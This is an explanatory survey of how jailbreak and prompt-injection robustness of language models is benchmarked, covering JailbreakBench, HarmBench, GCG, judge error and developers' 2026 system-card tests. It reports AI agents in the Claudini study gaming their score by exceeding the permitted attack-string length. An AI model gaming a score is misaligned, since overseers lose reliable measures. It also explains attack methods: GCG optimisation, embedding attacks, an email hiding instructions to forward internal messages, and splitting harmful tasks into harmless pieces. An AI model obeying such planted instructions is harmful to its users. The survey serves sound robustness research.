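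A model can also avoid jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, which makes Llama-2's resistance to three of the attacks less impressive. The benchmark flags a model or defense only if it refuses more than 90% of harmless requests, so Llama-2 is not flagged.

### What the designers kept and dropped

JailbreakBench looks like RobustBench because it uses the same website code, but its designers changed or dropped most of the rules that made RobustBench's scores comparable.

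| Feature | RobustBench | JailbreakBench | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Yes | Yes, using RobustBench's code | Kept |
| Fixed attack suite | AutoAttack for every ℓ∞ or ℓ2 model | Any attack, with four as baselines | Dropped |
| Admission rules | Three rules on how a classifier works | None on model design, but a flag for excessive refusals | Mostly dropped |
| Independent re-running | Maintainers run AutoAttack | Submitters run the test, and maintainers may check the results | Weakened |
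| Best known result | Lowest robust accuracy from any valid attack | Separate success rate for each attack | Changed |
| Collection to download | Trained robust networks | Attack prompts and code for defenses | Changed |
| Check on ordinary use | Clean accuracy | Refusals of harmless requests | Adapted |

RobustBench runs the same set of attacks on each new model, whereas JailbreakBench collects new attacks on a few models. Under JailbreakBench's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench* page, submitters provide one prompt per harmful request for both Vicuna and Llama-2, and can also cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using the same models makes new attacks easy to compare, but a new model gets no standard score unless someone attacks it.

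In this respect, JailbreakBench is closer to Robust ML, which also relied on volunteers. It also follows Tramèr's side of the 2020 argument, since it welcomes tailored attacks and prescribes no fixed one. Chao and colleagues said they set so few restrictions because the field was too young to have settled rules. They intended to tighten the benchmark later.

The lack of admission rules also lets in randomized defenses such as SmoothLLM, which RobustBench would reject.

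Storing the prompts partly makes up for the weaker independent checks. Anyone can resend them to Vicuna or Llama-2 and should get nearly the same result, although running a model through a commercial service instead of locally shifted success rates by 1 to 3 points. Commercial models are harder to check because their developers can change them, whereas a network in RobustBench's collection stays the same. After the team released its prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

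### HarmBench

HarmBench's developers came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and from three American universities and Microsoft. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) cites AutoAttack and RobustBench as earlier work on robustness but describes attacks on language models as a distinct problem, because the attacker can try any input that might lead to harmful output.

HarmBench reports at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. One overlooked setting was the number of tokens the model generates before the judge reads its answer. With the simple word-matching judges of earlier papers, this setting alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

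HarmBench is the larger benchmark, with 510 harmful behaviors. It has 200 ordinary text requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. The requests with context are meant to cover help that a search engine can't easily provide. In a small check, one team member searched Google for 20 requests from each of several datasets and found answers to half of those from AdvBench but to none of HarmBench's requests with context. The developers set aside 100 behaviors for tuning attacks and defenses, and forbid tuning on the other 410.

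The study covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, 24 of them open. The attacks included text optimized with gradients, prompts written by a language model, and handwritten jailbreaks. RobustBench's limits on pixel changes did not carry over to text, but PGD, an older image attack, remained useful against language models that accept images, where Mazeika and colleagues found it had a relatively high success rate.

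HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 that the team trained, plus a separate program for copyrighted text. It agreed with human labels on 93.19% of the team's own examples, compared with 88.37% for GPT-4. Chao and colleagues measured only 78.3% agreement for the same judge. Their test included harmless requests, on which it raised many false alarms, whereas HarmBench's developers had tested it on harmful ones. HarmBench also counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the resulting computer code has errors, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details.

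Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no single attack worked well on all of them. Within six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones. Vulnerability differed substantially between families, which suggests that training methods mattered more than size. The judge counts an attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak even if the model fails to complete it, so small models didn't appear safer merely because they lacked skill.

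HarmBench has a fixed collection of attacks, which JailbreakBench lacks, but doesn't combine them as AutoAttack does. Instead, Mazeika and colleagues ranked models by the attacks' average success rate. This is useful for comparing attacks of different kinds, but it has the weakness Carlini found in DEEPSEC's averages.

### Adversarial training for refusals

The team also adapted adversarial training to language models. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin with a compliant answer t. During training, their method, R2D2, runs GCG against the current model and then adjusts the model to lower two losses:

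L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(refusal | x)

Here x is the attacked prompt and f is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Lowering L_away makes the compliant answer less likely, and lowering L_toward makes a standard refusal more likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful.

GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters, too long to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves eight of them at a time with five GCG steps. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep the prompts varied. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

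GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, so both Llama models remained more robust on average across all attacks. On a test of general conversation, the new model scored 6.0, while a standard model built on the same base scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving general performance, though the loss resembles the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes in image classifiers.

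### Use and upkeep

HarmBench attracted more attention than JailbreakBench, judging by bookmarks on GitHub. SourcePulse listed 964 for HarmBench in May 2026 and 506 for JailbreakBench in February 2026. In August 2025, JailbreakBench had 394, about half of RobustBench's 735. The two jailbreak benchmarks were growing at similar rates: HarmBench gained 28 bookmarks in a month and JailbreakBench gained 23.

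Download figures suggest that researchers mostly reuse individual parts of the benchmarks. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *JailbreakBench* page listed 30,200 downloads of the requests, while PyPI had recorded only 323 downloads of JailbreakBench's software in a month of 2025. The gap is large, though the numbers come from different sites and may include automated downloads. Anyone can test the requests with another judge, other settings and other models, but the results then won't be comparable with the leaderboard's. HarmBench's judge is also used separately, with 13,500 downloads listed on Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* page.

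HarmBench still appears in the research literature as a standard. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents it as an answer to earlier, inconsistent tests and recommends it especially for improving attacks and defenses together. But its developers seem unlikely to release a successor. In *Expanding HarmBench*, racinkc1 (2025) reported that a contact at the Center for AI Safety said they planned no follow-up, though others were welcome to extend it. By May 2026, nobody had changed the code for about a year.

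JailbreakBench has also had little activity. Its developers released version 1.0.0 of the software in June 2024 and last updated the list of requests that September. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded no change to the code since April 4. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page, part of a database of test results, provides answers for five attack methods, only one more than the 2024 paper covered. If that reflects what researchers submitted, JailbreakBench had the same shortage of volunteers as Robust ML.

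Stanford AIMS also marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that scores are too close to their limit to distinguish between the systems tested. In the first results, one attack already succeeded on about 90% of requests against three of the four models. New attacks could score only slightly higher on those models, and by 2026 the models were far behind those in general use. By contrast, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench was still below 75% in 2026, even though its attack had stayed the same, so defenses had plenty of room to improve.

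Newer projects have started again with different measures. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests models in pairs of conditions to measure how well they withstand attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that choices unrelated to the attacks could affect results in the previous version. The new version therefore sets out the whole procedure, from experimental design to grading. FAR.AI, a safety research group, ranks current models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Unlike a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, that cost can keep rising as defenses improve.

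## Attempts at a standard attack for language models, and the obstacles

JailbreakBench does not prescribe a fixed attack, and HarmBench collects attacks without combining them into a single test. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) wrote that language models still had no equivalent of AutoAttack.

AutoAttack depends on five conditions that ordinary image classifiers meet but language models meet only partly or not at all. With an image classifier, the attacker may change the image only within a fixed limit, and can use the gradient of the loss to choose which changes to try. A program can determine with certainty whether the attack succeeded. The tester has a copy of the network and the resources to attack thousands of images.

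Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They list seven difficulties and find at least five of them in all but one of the research areas they examine. The areas include jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents that a model reads, and attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Small changes to images were a "toy" problem by comparison, and researchers have not solved even that after a decade. They warn that another decade of work on language models may also produce little.

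### A limit on the change

The limit on image changes ensures that the correct label stays the same. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks lack this constraint, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was. But without a limit, it is unclear which prompts should count as jailbreaks. For example, a prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it may succeed without exposing a real weakness.

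The missing limit also removes a useful check. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack is probably faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that automated attacks on language models often fail even without restrictions. When an attack fails, a tester therefore can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the attack's search was poor.

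A group that included Matthias Hein, one of AutoAttack's two designers, tried to supply a limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, allow only prompts that resemble ordinary text. They counted pairs of neighboring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens and estimated the probability that token b follows token a:

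P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

They add one to each count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of the seven values of 1/P. Every window in the prompt must have a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text in their validation data met. Counting pairs takes little compute, gives the same result for every model under test, and shows which pairs are unusual.

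Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to the limit and ran them on ten models. Under the limit, the average success rate fell from 89% to 82% for the template with random search and from 28% to 24% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It stayed at 13% for PAIR, whose prompts are already fluent. The limit makes these attacks easier to compare, but it is much looser than an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts only how unusual a prompt looks, and an attacker can still write any fluent text.

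### Why gradients work poorly on text

PGD can raise a color value by one step out of 255 and then check whether the loss has risen. Text has no such small steps. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a tester can compute a gradient for those numbers. But moving them a short way along the gradient usually gives an embedding that matches no token, so no written text can produce it.

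The attacker also needs something to optimize, and "harmful" is not a formula with a gradient. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced GCG, used a substitute. Their attack appends a string to the request and tries to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The loss is

L = −log p(agreeing opening | prompt)

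GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the string, based on a rough estimate of which ones would lower the loss. The estimate is unreliable because replacing a token is a large change, so GCG runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the replacement that gives the lowest loss. It then repeats the process. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single replacements, of which GCG tries a few hundred at each step.

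GCG was a large improvement over earlier methods. On Vicuna, an open model, it produced an exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. An older method that changed one preselected position at a time succeeded in 25%, and two methods that relied more directly on gradients never succeeded.

Even so, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak. The model may agree in its first few words and then refuse, or comply in words other than those the attack targets. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in an attack on an image defense.

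Researchers can avoid the jumps between tokens by changing the embeddings directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that this overcame models' safety training more efficiently than attacks on text or further training of the model. It also recovered information that developers had tried to delete from models. This attack is the closest to PGD of the language-model attacks described here. However, it requires full access to the model, and the altered embeddings need not correspond to anything a user could type. It is therefore a reasonable test of a model that anyone can download, but its success is weak evidence about the safety of a chatbot that accepts only text.

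### How a judge's errors change the result

Suppose that an attack really succeeds on 5% of requests. The judge recognizes every real success but also counts 4% of the failed attempts as successes. Of 1,000 requests, the judge counts the 50 real successes and 38 of the 950 failures, so it reports 8.8%. In general,

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f its false-positive rate. With a true rate of 50%, the same judge would report 52%. False positives therefore distort the results most for robust models, whose true rates are low.

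A tester who knew both s and f could calculate the true rate from the measured one, but the result is sensitive to small errors in f. If the judge's false-positive rate were 6% instead of 4%, a measured 8.8% would correspond to a true rate of only 3%.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A tester may count an attack as successful if the judge marks any one of its answers harmful. If the judge has a 4% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 34% after ten harmless answers and 98% after a hundred. AutoAttack can combine many attempts without this risk.

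Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how judges perform under attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 of HarmBench's requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. On average, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of request, so a false-positive rate measured in one study may not apply in another. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them does not guarantee a correct verdict.

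The near-chance result applies to difficult cases. People labeled only answers that a fifth judge had already counted as harmful, and the team then balanced the set between harmful and harmless answers by those labels. The four judges would probably score better on a full set of answers, which would include many plain refusals.

The study's correction for false positives is still useful. It multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. In the example above, precision is 50/88, or 57%, which brings 8.8% back to 5%. On one model, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack sampled a very large number of answers, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

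Even with a perfect judge, some success rates would not be comparable. Jailbreak papers often compare the success rate of a single attempt with that of the best of many attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They ask researchers to define which requests, which attacker and which kind of success a rate is supposed to describe before considering how well the judge measures it.

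### Access and cost

Many leading language models are available only through services that return text, so outsiders can't compute gradients. Developers may also add filters or change the model without notice. Limbach and colleagues lost their OpenAI account during preliminary tests, even though they had been granted access for this kind of research. For similar reasons, they did not try Anthropic's models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues suggested that developers give researchers access to versions that don't change for a guaranteed period. They also recommended working on open models, since nobody has made even small ones robust.

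Open models give researchers the access they need, but attacking them still takes a lot of computation. With its usual settings, GCG needs about 26 times as many passes through the model for one request as AutoAttack does for an image that withstands all four attacks. Each pass also takes more computation, because the language models in these tests usually have 7 billion parameters or more, over twenty times as many as the largest image network in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study. Schwinn and colleagues expect few outsiders to re-test language-model defenses as Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues re-tested image defenses.

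### Noise at every stage

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues traced unreliable results to the choice of requests, the attack, the model's answers and the judging.

Most collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the interval would extend about one percentage point on either side of the measured rate.

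Small differences in software also affect the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one version of Llama 3.1 with several reasonable setups, varying the template that formats a conversation, the filter for forbidden tokens and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. In another test, mishandling a single kind of whitespace reduced the success rate by 28%. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the whitespace often disappears when the program converts tokens back to text.

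Most tests, like JailbreakBench's, also make the model choose its most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so a model that refuses in the test may comply on one of many tries once deployed. For the last stage, the team compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

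Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers use larger collections of requests, run them in full, and document the setup completely. They advise comparing attacks that use the same resources or reach the same success rate, and reporting how often a defense refuses harmless requests. They also advise sampling several answers per prompt, using more than one judge, and checking about 100 judge decisions by hand for each new attack or defense.

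The paper also presents arguments against its own position. Small collections make experiments affordable, and image generation advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These arguments are a fair defense of research that finds large effects. For example, noise could not explain the gap between PAIR and random search on Llama-2 in JailbreakBench's first results. But many papers report improvements of a few points, which these tests are too imprecise to confirm.

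### Shared toolkits

Some of the same researchers built a toolkit, *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025), to reduce this noise. It provides tested versions of twelve attacks. A separate package provides thirteen judges and warns users when their settings differ from those in earlier papers. Since text has no equivalent of ε, the toolkit records the queries, time and arithmetic operations each attack uses. It counts the search for a prompt separately from the sampling of answers, because some attacks use nearly all their resources on one of the two.

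The toolkit also corrects errors in earlier code. Some attacks search over tokens and can find sequences that no typed text would produce, because the model's software would split the same text into different tokens. Existing filters missed some of these sequences in 94% of GCG runs. Such corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on the same model and requests, so the earlier code had made the model look safer than it was.

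In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automated adding attacks with a system of several AI agents that turns a published paper into working code. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks and test them on ten models with the same requests and judge. On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That is encouraging, but positive and negative differences cancel in an average, so if one attack scored 20 points too high and another 20 too low, their mean difference would be zero.

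Whether others will use these toolkits is uncertain. *AdversariaLLM* acknowledges that earlier ones were not widely used and that researchers often write their own code instead. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues blame inflexible, unreliable software and a lack of academic credit for maintaining it. Researchers do reuse parts of toolkits. Boreiko and colleagues adapted HarmBench's code for three of their five attacks, and Limbach and colleagues used JailbreakBench's requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used AdversariaLLM's attacks, but the two papers share several authors, so this is weak evidence of wider adoption.

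These toolkits make it easier to run attacks consistently, but the user still has to choose which ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that an intermediate version, which preceded MLCommons' current benchmark, classified jailbreaks by how they work, with fixed rules for assigning each to a class, and used the classes to select attacks. AutoAttack's designers had also picked attacks that fail in different circumstances, but they could check their choice against dozens of networks with exact scores.

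### Two candidates for a standard attack

Limbach and colleagues proposed Indirect Harmfulness Optimization as a single attack to fill AutoAttack's role. They train one language model to write prompts for another. A judge scores the answers, and the attacking model learns to write more prompts like those that scored well. The attack needs no gradients from the target, so it also works on a model surrounded by filters.

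The researchers compared the new attack with existing ones, allowing most of them the same 512 answers per request. On an open model with a defense called Circuit Breakers, the new attack succeeded on 62% of the requests used in training, and no other attack exceeded 32%. With a separate filter added, it succeeded on 35%, and no other attack exceeded 13%. On undefended models the new attack's advantage was small, and on one of them an existing attack did better.

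The attack is less standard than AutoAttack in two ways. Prompts learned on one model work less well on another that is much more or much less robust, so a tester may have to retrain the attacker for each target. The attack also learns from a judge and can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. One author checked answers without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that automated judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%. After correction, the new attack still did considerably better than its strongest rival.

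In *Claudini* (2026), researchers in Tübingen, London and the MATS research program fixed the computing budget and the scoring but not the attack, and had AI agents write new attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods, tried changes and built on whatever worked. Against an open model that screens requests for safety, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with just under 50% for the best existing one. Most of the improvement came from combining known methods and tuning their settings.

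The team argues that any new defense should have to survive this kind of search. *Claudini* automates the adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues called for in 2020, but its algorithms need full access to the model. The agents also needed supervision. After running out of real improvements, one of them began gaming the score, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the attack string. These tricks did not help when the team tested them on new requests.

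### A fixed test or an open-ended search

Some researchers doubt that language models need an AutoAttack. They argue that the field has moved from an artificial problem to the real one, a view that both Rando and colleagues and Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues discuss. Real attackers face a whole system with filters and monitoring, and they can try anything. People have found that simple rewordings of a request defeat many leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. A fixed set of attacks would also miss the next such weakness, while open-ended search by people or models might find it.

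Rando and colleagues accept this argument for research that aims to expose dangerous weaknesses, because a convincing demonstration of harm is valuable even if nobody can measure harmfulness exactly. But they think research that aims to understand robustness needs narrow, well-defined problems, like those that ℓp limits once provided. For example, Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden input, then testing whether an attack can extract the key. The tester could tell clearly whether the attack had succeeded, and would know in advance that success was possible.

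*Claudini* provides some evidence that such artificial problems are useful. In one experiment, the agents developed their algorithms by making small models output random sequences of tokens, a task that needs no judge. The best of these algorithms then succeeded on all 50 test cases against an unrelated, much larger model trained to ignore planted instructions. The best existing method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%.

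But the agents differed greatly in skill. On the random-sequence task, the strongest agent's best algorithm reached an average loss of 0.24 on new targets, while the weakest agent's best reached 3.64. A defense that survives one agent's search might fail against another's, so scores from different years would be comparable only if testers also ran the newer agent on the older defenses.

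## How developers and outside evaluators test language models, 2025–2026

Developers of the leading language models report their robustness tests in system cards, documents they publish with new models. Image researchers could run AutoAttack on any network and compare the result with RobustBench's table. Each language-model developer instead picks its own mix of tests, and many of those tests use attacks that only the developer or its contractors have.

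The tests cover jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys when its user asks for a summary of the inbox. A program can check whether the messages were sent, so these tests rely less on unreliable judges than jailbreak tests do.

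### Tests in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic published its card on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public. The table lists the main robustness tests from the two companies, including two that OpenAI also used for later GPT-6 models.

| Test | Attack | Who ran it | What a repeat would need |
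|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | Gray Swan, a security company | The collected attacks |
| Anthropic: Shade, for coding agents | Program trained on the test scenarios | Gray Swan | The trained attacker |
| Anthropic: browser attacks | Developed on an older model, then reused | Anthropic | The 110 test environments |
| Anthropic: rewind-attacker, for cyber misuse | Adaptive, by a language model | Anthropic | A model without safety training, and the tasks |
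| Anthropic: human red teaming | Adaptive, by people | Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs | Expert time |
| OpenAI: static jailbreaks | Fixed | OpenAI | OpenAI's prompts |
| OpenAI: multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive, over a conversation | OpenAI | The attack procedure |
| OpenAI: prompt injection | Generated by a trained attacker model | OpenAI | The attacker model |

Anthropic doesn't mention AutoAttack, JailbreakBench or HarmBench in its sections on robustness, and OpenAI names no public benchmark in its section headings. Both companies use fixed and adaptive attacks together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two further models, has a separate section for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for static ones.

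Since then, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. The review outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the card for Fable 5.2 again covers prompt injection in agents.

### A fixed benchmark built from public contests

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. It removed duplicate attacks, kept those that worked on many models, and grouped them into 37 scenarios, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments.

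The benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after fifteen. For its predecessor, Fable 5, the rates were 0.6% and 6.5%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's result rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. At that level the benchmark can hardly register further improvement.

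Models that contestants attacked usually score worse than others, because the contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that contestants developed every attack against some other model. Carlini had criticized DEEPSEC for testing image defenses this way. Choosing attacks that transfer well reduces the problem but does not remove it, so an attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly might succeed more often.

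The comparison between companies is also uneven. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general misuse filters but without their special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

### What a stronger attacker changed

Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tests coding agents with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

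Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. All four models could reason before acting. The probes scan incoming material for hidden instructions.

| Model | First Shade | First Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
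| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the scores. Without probes, Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1, but with them it was the weakest of the four. AutoAttack had also reordered the image defenses in 2020.

The share of successful attempts also makes the models look safer than a worst-case count would. Under AutoAttack's worst-case rule, Fable 5.1 with its probes resisted the stronger Shade in 4 of the 40 scenarios, because at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in each of the other 36.

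Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. Attackers usually don't know the exact task an agent is doing, and hundreds of attempts would raise the chance that someone notices. This is a good reason not to read 12.80% as a forecast, but the test is still useful for comparing models. Anthropic plans to make the stronger Shade its main benchmark for coding agents.

The figures for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers any request that a filter for cybersecurity misuse flags. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in the stronger test and 95% in the first one, and all the successful attacks in the stronger test were against it. Shade failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

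That result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the newer model is immune. Shade had trained on earlier models, and the filter had already diverted most of the requests, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Testing the whole system shows what users get, but evaluators would need to test the model alone to learn whether its robustness depends on the filter. RobustBench avoided this problem by listing single networks that meet strict rules.

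Attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen succeeded much less often. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with Anthropic's strongest protection, which adds a second filter on the agent's actions. But Anthropic had developed the browser attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the protection works against an attacker who tries to beat both filters.

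Even a specialist company can set up such tests incorrectly. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had let the models reason first, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the results in this card.

### OpenAI's attacker model

OpenAI generates many of its prompt injections with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August 2026 update. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages or files succeeded 3.77% of the time.

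Two months later, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, according to 鲍's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Both models also withstood multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts OpenAI gave the attacker. Results at several attempt limits are more informative than a single success rate because they show whether a defense holds or only delays the attacker.

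But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's method for adversarial training. A model trained against one attacker may do well against that attacker but worse against others, as HarmBench's developers found with their R2D2 method. The scores against GPT-Red are therefore better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the models would resist an unfamiliar attack.

Training also made a large difference on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To support its broader claim that Astra is harder to jailbreak, OpenAI cites offline tests and a program of testing by its own staff and outsiders.

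### Human testers and disputed jailbreaks

People can find weaknesses that no program has been trained to detect. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get it to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The testers didn't get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different tasks.

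The testers reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. In ten, the testers had split the job into harmless-looking pieces that the company's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw. Four of those ten sessions led to a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether the ten count as jailbreaks depends on whether a tester judges each answer separately or what an attacker can build from all of them, an ambiguity that image tests don't have.

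Anthropic's own rewind-attacker test addresses part of this problem by giving the attacker a concrete goal. The attacker, a language model without safety training, gets 400 calls to the protected model. It sees which requests the safeguards block and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automated check determines whether it reached the goal on a test machine. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

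The company grades each jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It reports no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This scale is useful for deciding what to fix first, but the company applies it to its own product.

Outsiders may not accept a test's result. Soon after Fable 5 launched, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A short program could have settled such a dispute on RobustBench.

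### The Attacker Moves Second

Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper, when it warns against fixed benchmarks. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and eleven others wrote it. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other institutions, so employees of competing developers criticized their field's methods together.

"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) examines twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some added warnings to the prompt, some retrained the model, and others filtered its input. Their designers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them, and had usually tested them against a fixed list of known attacks or with a weak search that took no account of the defense.

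Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses with four general kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search guided by a language model, and prompts written by people. Each automated attack proposes a batch of prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to make the next batch. The team adjusted this process to each defense and gave it far more computation than the original tests had used. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

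For the human attacks, the team ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants beat every defense they faced, including ones that had been hard to break with automated attacks. That result supports Tramèr's earlier argument that a standard program can't replace a person who studies the defense. Such evidence is hard to standardize, though, because another contest would draw different people.

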